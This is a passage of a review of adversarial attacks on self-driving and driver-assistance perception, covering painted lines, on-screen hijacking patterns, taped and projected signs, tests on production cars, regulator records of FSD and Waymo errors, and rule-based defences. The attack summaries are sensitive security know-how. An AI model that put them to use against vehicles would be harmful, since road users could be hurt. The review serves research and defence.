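Suppose the best score so far is 10. The model predicts 10 for one pattern, with a standard deviation of 1, and 9 for another, with a standard deviation of 4. The expected improvement is about 0.4 for the first and 1.1 for the second, so the search tries the second, whose outcome is less certain. After 400 random drives, this method found successful patterns faster than random or grid search.

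The search also needs a score to maximise, and the choice of score strongly affected the results. The table shows the share of 600 drives in which the imitation network left its lane or crashed.

| Score that the search maximised | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 42.8% |
| Total difference from normal steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

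These rates come from a search that concentrates on patterns likely to work, so they don't measure the chance that a random skid mark would cause an accident.

On straight roads, the imitation network often recovered because its training had included random shifts of the car's starting position, which taught it to steer back. The first score summed steering angles, so steering left and then right cancelled out, and the score missed many successful attacks. The 2019 study had called straight driving rather robust, which looks too optimistic under the third score. By that score, 95.2% of drives on the right turn ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none on the left turn.

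To find out why right turns were so risky, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest responses to the parts of the picture that produced them. Without an attack, the network mainly followed the double yellow line and steered right (+0.58 on the network's scale). With the black lines, it responded mostly to the lines and steered left (−0.18), much as it did on an ordinary left turn (−0.24), when it responded mostly to the kerb. The researchers suggest that the network responded to the painted lines as if they were a kerb. This is plausible, though it rests on one example of each case. The network used only the current picture, so it could not use earlier ones that showed no kerb.

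The researchers also looked for lines that would send the car down a different road at a junction without any infraction. They found such lines for five of six combinations of intended and actual direction. Even for the easiest combination, only 25.9% of the patterns tried worked.

### A moving screen that changes the route

Paint can't change when the car recovers. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a screen on the back of a car driving in front of the victim. The attackers computed a set of patterns in advance, each meant to make the victim's network steer by a certain amount. The attack also runs in a closed loop. A rear-facing camera measures where the victim is going, and software switches to whichever pattern should bring it back to the course the attackers want.

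The tests used a newer version of CARLA and two newer networks: SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, and TCP, a convolutional network. Each network drove 39 routes, and for each the attack brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of them. Across both networks, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. The networks kept trying to return to their planned route, so the attack could fail at each extra junction. Some failures were simulator crashes.

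The hijacked cars ran no red lights. At two of five stop signs, they stopped behind the lead car but then followed it over the line without stopping again. In a test of 14 combinations of weather and light on a single route, the attack failed in two cases of heavy rain and one of low sun, which changed the colours of the screen. A filter that smooths high-contrast areas of the picture reduced the attack's successes from 13 of 14 routes to 9.

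The published comparisons don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the car carrying it. A driving network may tend to follow the vehicle ahead, and testing the same car with a blank screen would show how much. The attackers also needed access to the victim's network or a similar one. Patterns computed for one version of TCP worked on two others, but all three share the same basic design. Sun and colleagues also drove a small model car indoors behind a phone displaying the patterns. These turned its steering left and right as intended, but the car had no planned route from which they could divert it.

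### What simulation can't settle

Boloor's networks learned to drive in CARLA, so both their training and the test roads were simulated. A real camera adds glare, blur and dirt. The stop-sign study avoided part of this problem by measuring detection with a real camera, but it used a phone and tested only on sunny days. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier comparisons found that results in LGSVL correlate strongly with physical tests of the same set-up. This is stronger evidence that the simulated braking is realistic than that an object nobody has tested outdoors would look the same in reality.

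Some of the software is old. Apollo 7.0 was the latest version that ran stably with LGSVL, and Boloor's networks date from 2017 and 2018. The 2026 hijacking study shows that newer end-to-end networks are still vulnerable to patterns in the camera picture, but it does not show that painted lines would still work on them.

Most of the simulated cars also lacked information that a driverless car may have. Boloor and colleagues switched off lidar because their networks used only the camera. A stored map could reveal a missing stop sign, and comparing the car's position with its planned route could expose a hijacking. The stop-sign and hijacking studies suggest cross-checks with other sensors, but neither tested them. Extra sensors don't remove every error. In the TrashFuzz tests, Apollo received both camera images and lidar data and still mistook bins for pedestrians.

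## Tests on production cars

Since 2019, several groups have tried to make production cars react wrongly to signs on a real road or track. At first, each group used one or two cars.

### Printed speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a car electronics supplier, tested the sign reader of an unnamed car. They couldn't see the network or its scores, so they built their signs against their own classifier, trained on German speed limits, and relied on the signs also fooling the car's network. They extended the method of Sitawarin and colleagues by drawing new random views at every step of the optimisation and by imitating changes in outdoor light more closely. The Harman team also kept its changes to shades of grey, because other colours stand out on a speed limit sign, which is mostly black digits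 on white. They thought people might take the result for wear or sun damage, but did not ask anyone.

The team expected fewer than 5% of such signs to transfer, so finding a few that worked would have meant printing hundreds. Instead, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier that had not been used to build the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognized the clean sign. The team picked a smaller set of these by hand and printed it at full size.

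The team drove several laps of a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours, passing a mix of clean and altered signs. They recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% is a share of signs, not of frames or drives, and covers only the signs left after a filter removed over 90% of the candidates. It includes both signs that made the car report the limit the attackers had chosen and signs that unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted no reaction as a failed attack, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a sound response. A study of hiding attacks would have counted it as a success.

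### A digit with a longer stroke

The best-known test on a real car used a piece of tape. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the security company's researchers first computed stickers to fool their own webcam classifier. They then put the stickers on a 35 mph sign, and when they drove up to it in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, the display showed 85 mph. Both cars' cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

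The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the misreading would stop. It continued even with a single short strip that lengthened one stroke of the 3. The computation had helped them find the weakness, but the final attack didn't need it.

Drivers of these cars could set the cruise control to the displayed limit by double-tapping a lever, and the car then accelerated towards 85 mph by itself. The testers braked well before it reached that speed, so the figure in MIT Technology Review's headline, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, is the difference between the two limits rather than a measured gain in speed. The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake. McAfee calls the misreading highly reproducible, but its report doesn't give the number of runs and refers readers to a separate list of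 tests.

The taped sign may not have been an adversarial input. According to McAfee, many people who saw it didn't realise that anyone had altered it. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports Mobileye's reply that a person could have misread the sign too. Both claims can be true, since someone who took the sign for an ordinary 85 would also notice no alteration. Nobody asked people which number they read. If most of them had read 85, the camera would have given the same answer as they did, and the sign would not meet the definition. Drivers could still have used the setting to reject that reading, because a limit of 85 makes no sense on a 35 mph street, but these Teslas evidently made no such check.

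Tesla fitted this camera system from 2014 to 2016, according to Futurism's *Cruise Uncontrolled*. It told the researchers it would not fix that generation. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread them, though McAfee describes that test as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's technology by then.

### Signs and people made of light

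In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with "phantoms", images of objects that weren't physically there, shown with a projector or on a digital billboard. They tested a Tesla Model X with two successive versions of Tesla's driving computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and a Mobileye 630, a separate device that warns the driver.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University made a Tesla brake by projecting a pedestrian onto the road, and made a Mobileye system announce a wrong speed limit by projecting a road sign. The projections worked at night, when they were visible, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. In a later experiment, the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

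Accounts differ on how short the display can be. According to the researchers' summary, a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Kaspersky, a security company that reported on a talk by the researchers, gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye and about 400 for the Tesla. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and about 7 metres in 400.

A detector that labels a picture of a stop sign as a stop sign has done what it was trained to do, but it doesn't recognize that the sign is part of an advertisement. These attacks therefore don't depend on a quirk of one network. Nassi and colleagues also think the Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. Removing that policy would put real pedestrians at risk when only the camera detects them.

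Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, adds the missing judgement using only the camera. Four small networks each examine one property of a detected object: the light it reflects, its surroundings, its surface or its depth. A final step combines their outputs. In tests it flagged 99.4% of phantoms and no real objects, though a finite test can't show that the false-alarm rate would stay at zero on the road. That rate matters more than the detection rate because cars encounter real signs constantly and phantoms almost never, so even a small rate of false alarms would make them ignore many real signs.

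GhostBusters also seems poorly suited to detecting printed attacks. A poster on a post is a solid object that reflects daylight much as a sign does, so probably only the check on surroundings would help, and only if the attacker put the poster in an odd place.

The Tesla computers in these tests are no longer the newest. Tesla had replaced HW 2.5 with HW 3 before the billboard experiment and began to replace HW 3 in 2023.

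### One car from 2021

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, made altered 40 km/h signs to fool the detector YOLOv5, which they had trained on Chinese road signs. They first filmed the signs from a moving car and ran the detector on the video. The attack meant to hide the sign worked in 96% of frames, and two attacks meant to change its label worked in 90% and 93%. A false sign generated from a blank image worked in only 60%.

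They then drove a new 2021 car past two of the signs, one designed to hide the 40 and one designed to be read as anything other than a 40. The car could read only speed limits and displayed them only after passing the sign. The 40 did not appear on its screen after either sign, but the screen can't show whether the car missed the sign or gave it a label that it doesn't display.

Jia and colleagues call this outcome potentially life-threatening, but a missing icon is weak evidence for that. They later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once.

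### Four popular cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such results hold for cars in general. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the models. The four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both.

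Wang's group chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had fooled detectors they weren't built against in physical tests. These were the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues made for YOLO v2, an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, and an attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the original detectors, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

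The researchers computed each of the three attacks against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations. They tested each one in three drives on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

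All four cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. With the altered signs, the attacks failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled unfamiliar detectors 51.6% of the time on average.

The two successful attacks, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and the attack of Zhao and colleagues, both involved the stop sign and the one car that read both kinds of sign. The attack of Jia and colleagues had the highest success rate against unfamiliar detectors, at 89.8%, but failed on every car. The stickers had a rate of only 18.9% against those detectors but worked every time in one combination of car and sign. In this small sample, success against research detectors did not predict which attack would work on a car.

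The 6.67% figure is a share of drives and the 51.6% figure is a share of frames, so they are not directly comparable. Three runs are also weak evidence about a single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases. Together, the 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on such cars. Wang and colleagues say they stopped at three because thirty runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and the light would change too much in that time.

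### Why a car is hard to make forget a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs, the spatial memorisation described earlier, caused much of the gap. To test for this memory, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did.

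A memory like this makes sense for the driver, because a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies. It also makes a real sign harder to hide than a false one is to plant, as the earlier example with five stretches showed, and the gap widens as the car gets more chances. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The attack hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

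0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A false sign that succeeds just as often at each moment gets into memory with probability

1 − (1 − 0.9)^10 ≈ 1

An attack that succeeds at 90% of individual moments would hide a sign on about one drive in three, but would show a false sign on practically every drive. To work on half of all drives, an attack that hides a sign would have to succeed at 93% of moments, while one that shows a false sign would need only 7%.

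The number of chances depends on the speed. If a car can detect a clean sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a sign, it has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances. Researchers usually measure an attack over a few stretches of road instead, such as every 5 metres. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate success per drive from those measurements:

SysHA = ∏ (*f*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *g*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*)

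SysHA is the estimate for a hiding attack, and SysAA is the estimate for an appearing attack. The number of measured stretches is *n*, *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the hiding attack works, and *g*ᵢ is the same share for the appearing attack. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together. The exponent counts each stretch once for every chance that falls within it.

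The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, for example, were designed for the detector YOLO v2. They hid the sign from it in 42%, 10%, 24%, 65%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in successive 5-metre stretches going outwards from the sign, an average of 57%. At 30 mph, if the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 2.2 chances over these 30 metres, and the formula gives 15%. If half a second is enough, it gives 2%. Wang and colleagues average over three speeds and twenty values of *t* between 0.05 and 1 second, and get 6.6%. The result depends heavily on the time needed to store a sign, which nobody has measured. The memory test showed only that one second is long enough.

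The formula does have an advantage over the plain average. If a detector can't find even a clean sign at the far end of the measured range, those distant frames count as successes and raise the attack's average score. In the formula's product, a stretch with 100% success multiplies the result by one, which leaves it unchanged.

| Hiding attack | Own detector, share of frames | Own detector, estimated share of drives | Six other detectors, share of frames | Six other detectors, estimated share of drives |
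|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the three attacks unexpectedly have a higher estimated success rate against unfamiliar detectors than against the ones they were built on. The last column averages over six detectors, so one or two that nearly always missed the altered sign could explain this. The average is a poor guide to how an attack would do against any one detector.

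### Seven observations

Wang and colleagues sum up their study in seven observations:

1. A published attack can fool a production car on every run, but the success doesn't carry over to other cars or other signs.
2. Spatial memorisation is common in commercial sign readers.
3. With equal success at each moment, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, and the gap can reach 93.8 percentage points.
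4. Hiding attacks that seem effective when researchers count frames may hardly work per drive, even when the attacker knows the detector.
5. Against unfamiliar detectors, the estimated success of hiding attacks per drive is only about 13%.
6. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues beat their appearing attack when Wang's group counted frames, but per drive the appearing attack did better, with 87.6% against 45.1% on the detector they had designed it for and 64.2% against 12.4% on others.
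7. A refinement can look valuable and add almost nothing. A nested pattern, meant to make a false sign work at more distances, raised success from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but only from 98.2% to 100% of drives.

The third observation holds because an attack that succeeds at every moment of a run also succeeds at least once, so succeeding at least once can't be less likely. With five independent chances at the same rate, the gap between the two probabilities is widest at 50%, where it is 93.8 points, as in the earlier example. It closes as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Morgulis's signs worked on almost every lap or not at all, which supports the earlier doubt about treating the chances as independent.

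The car tests fit the second observation less well than the estimates do. The one car without a memory for signs withstood all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that the attacks fooled had such a memory and was also tested on a stop sign. If memory were the main protection, the results should have been reversed. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter a great deal, and Wang and colleagues claim only that memory "might be" a major factor. They suggest that some commercial detectors may be weaker than research ones because manufacturers tune them to avoid false alarms or take years to adopt newer designs, but they cannot check this because the software is closed.

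The low speed probably made the attack harder. At 5 mph, a car that needs one second to store a sign has about 13 chances to do so over 30 metres, compared with about two at 30 mph. An attack that blocks 90% of those chances would hide the sign on about 24% of drives at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The researchers chose 5 mph because it was the speed limit on the roof. The 6.67% result may therefore understate how well the same stickers would work at the speeds at which people normally approach stop signs, although faster driving also blurs the picture and changes what the camera records.

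### False signs in late 2025

DiffSign's 97% success on two production cars in November 2025 seems to contradict the 6.67%. But DiffSign made false signs appear, and the four-car study tried to hide real ones. For a car with a memory, these are tasks of very different difficulty. If a false sign succeeds at only 30% of moments and the car has ten chances to see it, the sign reaches the display on

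1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

of drives. A poster that fails most of the time can therefore produce the reported figure, though DiffSign's posters may have been much stronger than that.

A car's memory for signs can also spoil an appearing test. If the false sign from the previous run is still in the car's memory, the next run will look like a success even if the poster has no effect. Ma and colleagues moved the car away after each run and made sure that its memory was empty before the next.

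The two studies also used different cars and signs. DiffSign covers a whole poster, whereas the hiding attacks were limited to stickers on a real sign, which kept its shape and most of its colour. No study has tried a hiding attack and an appearing attack on the same production cars, so the share of the gap that memory explains remains an estimate. The closest evidence is the sixth observation, in which one team tested both kinds of attack on the same research detectors.

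Because the car stores the signs it detects, a defence against hiding needs to work only once for the car to keep the real sign, but a defence against false signs has to work at every moment. If GhostBusters caught a lasting projection with its reported 99.4% success rate at each of ten independent moments, the projection would get through at least once on about 6% of drives.

How a car's memory of sign readings affects misreadings, such as the 35 that became an 85, is unknown. Wang and colleagues say it depends on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the attacker has to fool the car at the greatest distance, where the sign looks small. If it does, only the last reading before the car passes a speed limit sign counts. For a stop sign, the display might alternate between the right sign and the wrong one.

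### How many cars these results cover

Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes the sales of all five candidate brands and the researchers tested only four. Removing the untested brand leaves between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand uses the same sign reader as the one car tested, which the researchers did not check.

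Because the vulnerable car isn't named, other researchers also can't repeat the test on the same car, and owners can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed the stop sign. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers but don't say whether the maker of the vulnerable car has changed its software. That company doesn't seem to have responded publicly since, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the measurement on 2025 or 2026 models.

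The study tested only hiding attacks computed against public detectors. An attacker who could take a car's sign reader apart, or try many signs on it as the Harman team did with its television and second classifier, might do better than 6.67%. Stored maps didn't affect the results, because the signs stood on a roof where no map would show them. On a public road, a car that compares its camera images with a map could notice that the camera had missed a stop sign, but for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, the researchers found no evidence that the car uses anything except the camera.

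## Mistakes of deployed systems when nobody is attacking

In July 2021 a Tesla on a public road treated the moon as a traffic light. Gulf Today (2021) describes a video by the driver, Jordan Nelson, in which the touchscreen kept showing yellow-light warnings and the car kept trying to slow down while a bright moon was ahead. Such cases show which mistakes cars make when nobody is trying to mislead them, in conditions that researchers did not choose.

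### The moon and a lorry full of traffic lights

At night a driver often sees only the lit disc of a traffic light, not its housing, and so can't see where a single yellow disc sits among the three lights. The moon looks about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre signal lens seen from about 34 metres. But after one second of driving towards it at 60 km/h, a real lens would look twice as wide, while the moon would look the same. People also know where traffic lights hang. The video can't show why the software missed both cues.

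It isn't clear which software made the mistake. Gulf Today calls it Autopilot, but Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, attributes the mistake to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious package. Levin also describes cases from 2020 and 2021 in which owners said that the sun, a stop sign on a billboard and a Burger King sign had fooled their cars. If the owners are right, a car can sometimes mistake an unaltered logo for a signal or a sign, which did not happen with the unaltered logos that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

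The lorry case is a different kind of mistake, in which the car recognised the object but ignored its setting. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a Model 3 owner using Autopilot at over 80 mph (130 km/h) in 2021, whose display showed a constant stream of traffic lights. He was behind a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. The network had labelled them correctly, but lights on a lorry don't control traffic. The stop sign on the billboard and the billboard tests of Nassi and colleagues produced the same sort of error.

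These stories rest on owners' videos, which are good evidence that the mistakes happened but not of how often they happen. People post a clip when the car brakes for the moon, but not on the many nights when it doesn't. The software is also at least five years old.

### Red lights and Full Self-Driving

For recent software, the best records come from regulators. On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, which steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, lists 58 reports of traffic violations. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were hurt, none fatally.

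Eighteen complaints and one media report concern red lights, and they describe three kinds of failure. Some cars allegedly didn't stop fully, some didn't stay stopped until the light changed, and some didn't detect or display the right signal. Only the last is clearly an error of perception. In six further reports, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. At least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop, so they probably hadn't missed the light entirely. They may have misread it a moment later, mistaken a neighbouring lane's signal for their own, or detected the red light but responded incorrectly.

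Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Random errors would be scattered over many places, so something about that junction probably caused the error repeatedly, much as a printed sign does in an experiment. The cause may have been the placement of the lights or an entry in a map, but NHTSA hasn't said.

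By 3 December, complaints to NHTSA had risen from 44 to 62. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the software classified the signals and signs, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the software then planned to do. An investigator could use these data to separate perception errors from planning errors, which isn't possible with a video from inside the car.

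In January, six weeks after NHTSA's request for information, Tesla (2026) could not yet say how many incidents it knew of. It asked for more time because a keyword search had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, and staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February.

### A stop sign on the side of a bus

American school buses carry a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off, and traffic has to wait until it folds back. On 17 October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after one of its driverless cars went past an extended stop sign. According to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, the car drove along the whole left side of the bus, near students who were getting off.

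When Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, it attributed the error to features that keep a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, rather than to a failure to recognise the stop arm. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars did slow or stop for buses, but while a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The behaviour began with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

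The car responded correctly to the bus at first, then made an error of prediction and planning that better sign recognition would not have prevented. This explanation comes from Waymo, though, and covers only the incidents the company assigned to this cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

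The immediate mistake was a person's, although software that could identify the signals reliably would not have needed human help. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that human judgment is not always a reliable standard for evaluating a machine. A person viewing the scene remotely can misread a flashing light and a stop sign, and drivers at the scene can see them and keep going.

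Waymo had finished installing its software fix by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into 2,895 cars, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after the installation was finished (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. The fix addressed one planning fault, and the Austin case suggests that the same violation has at least one other cause.

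### Closure signs that driverless cars passed

The clearest official record of driverless cars missing real signs is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. In six events at closed motorway ramps in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. Waymo doesn't mention any damage to the signs.

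On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven cases were perception errors. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The fix improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down under uncertainty is sensible because it helps even when the software doesn't identify a sign.

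Five of the Phoenix events happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but cars in one fleet run the same software, so whatever causes an error in one car will tend to cause it in the next one to arrive. For the same reason, an altered sign that works as an attack on one car would probably work on most cars running that version.

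AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that on 9 October 2026 NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing allegations that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted limits near schools. The evidence so far is only one report to the agency, three from social media, and some video links. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours, so a car could read the number correctly and still misjudge whether the limit was in force.

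### What European law requires of a speed-limit reader

American investigators look at errors after they happen, while the European Union requires a test of speed limit sign reading before a vehicle type goes on sale. The test covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or slows the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how the system must perform.

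Manufacturers must design the system "to avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", but this general duty sets no maximum rate. The system must also recognise every sign that shows a number and determine the limit within two seconds of the car passing it, or about 56 metres at 100 km/h. Approval also involves a test drive. The European Commission's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2021/1958 de la Comisión* (2021), a correction to the Spanish text, requires urban streets, rural roads, and motorways or dual carriageways to each make up at least a quarter of the route.

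The rule about recognising every number applies only to signs whose design, size and position follow national standards, and which show no fading, bending, cracking or vandalism that materially affects how they look. Most of the altered signs in the experiments fall outside these conditions, or at least a manufacturer could argue so. A system could therefore meet the requirement and still misread a 35 with a strip of tape on it. The exemption is understandable, since no camera can read a sign that has lost its digits, but it also excludes the signs that people and networks are most likely to read differently.

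The regulation also counts a sign only if it applies to at least one lane of the car's own carriageway and to the car's category of vehicle. A limit for lorries, or one on a parallel slip road, is therefore the wrong answer even when the camera reads the digits correctly. The system may use map data as well as the camera, which helps it rule out such signs. Map data could also help against a false sign if the software treats a large conflict between sign and map as a reason for doubt. If the system has no reading and has to assume a limit, it must show a question mark next to the number.

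Manufacturers have to report how often drivers switch the system off and how often they override the speed limit it detects. The European Commission was to receive these figures at least every six months for two years from July 2024. The figures can't serve as error rates, because a driver who overrides a limit of 50 may know that the real limit is 80, or may want to go faster.

### Counting errors, and attacks

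The documents rarely include the denominator needed to calculate an error rate. Fifty-eight reports among 2.88 million Teslas is about one for every 50,000 cars, but that is not the chance of a car running a red light, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD and a driver who brakes in time has little reason to write to a regulator. For this reason, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) sent the agency a letter that cited a Reuters investigation and complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data on automated vehicles. Markey was arguing against Tesla's safety claims, but neither side's claims are easy to check without public mileage figures.

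Waymo is a partial exception. NHTSA estimated that its cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. Waymo counted 12 school-bus citations for its planning fault between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars would have driven about 14 million miles, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. This rate is a weak measure of how the cars behave near buses, because the number of stopped school buses they met isn't public, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, referred to a letter that listed 19 illegal passings in Austin alone.

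Regulators did not mention a tampered sign in any of their accounts of these incidents, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the lorry case as unintentional. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack in traffic. The companies' mandatory reports to NHTSA concern crashes, so an altered sign that only put the wrong number on a dashboard would not appear in them. A driver whose car misread a subtly altered sign, such as McAfee's taped speed limit, would probably blame the car. To establish whether the sign had been altered, an investigator would need the car's log and a photograph of the sign from the same day.

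## Defences that check shape, colour and context

A simple cross-check would catch many of the errors described so far. A blue square reported as a stop sign has the wrong shape and colour, and the moon doesn't grow in the image as a car drives towards it. A detected stop sign should be a red octagon, stand where signs are normally placed, and grow at the rate a fixed object does as the car approaches. Software can test each of these conditions separately and compare the results, much as GhostBusters did for projected images. An attacker then has to cause several consistent errors at once.

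### Rules that tie a sign to its border

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) added such checks to GTSRB-CNN, one of the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues fooled with stickers. Smaller models each check for one feature, such as an octagonal border, and logical rules connect their outputs to the sign's label.

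A permissive rule names a cue that is enough to establish a label, such as "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign". A preventative rule names a cue that the label requires, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, the border must be an octagon". Both rules use the same cue for stop signs because no other sign is octagonal. A 50 km/h sign must have a round red border, but so must a 20 km/h sign, so the permissive rule for the 50 km/h sign uses the digits.

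The researchers wrote one rule of each kind for 12 German signs. Six of these, including stop and yield, have a border unique within the set. The other six, including three speed limits, need a check on their content.

The pipeline isolates the sign's border with GrabCut, which separates an object from its background without a neural network. It passes only the border pixels to a small network that outputs yes or no. To check the content, it keeps the inside of the sign, traces the contours with an edge filter and passes the tracing to another network. The pipeline has 18 of these auxiliary models. Gürel and colleagues trained the permissive ones to make few false detections, even if they miss some cues, and the preventative ones to miss few cues, even if they make some false detections.

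A graphical model, which is a formula for combining uncertain statements, weighs all the answers. The probability of a candidate label *o* is proportional to

exp( *b*ₒ + *w*₀ · [*o* = *s*₀] + Σ *w*ᵢ · [*s*ᵢ ⇒ *o*] + Σ *w*ⱼ · [*o* ⇒ *s*ⱼ] )

Here *s*₀ is the main classifier's answer, *sᵢ* are the answers of the permissive models and *sⱼ* are those of the preventative models. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The *w*s are weights that the pipeline learns from examples, and *b*ₒ is a constant for each label. The arrow means "implies", so a rule "if A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. A rule about an absent cue therefore counts as satisfied.

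### How an octagon can overturn a speed limit

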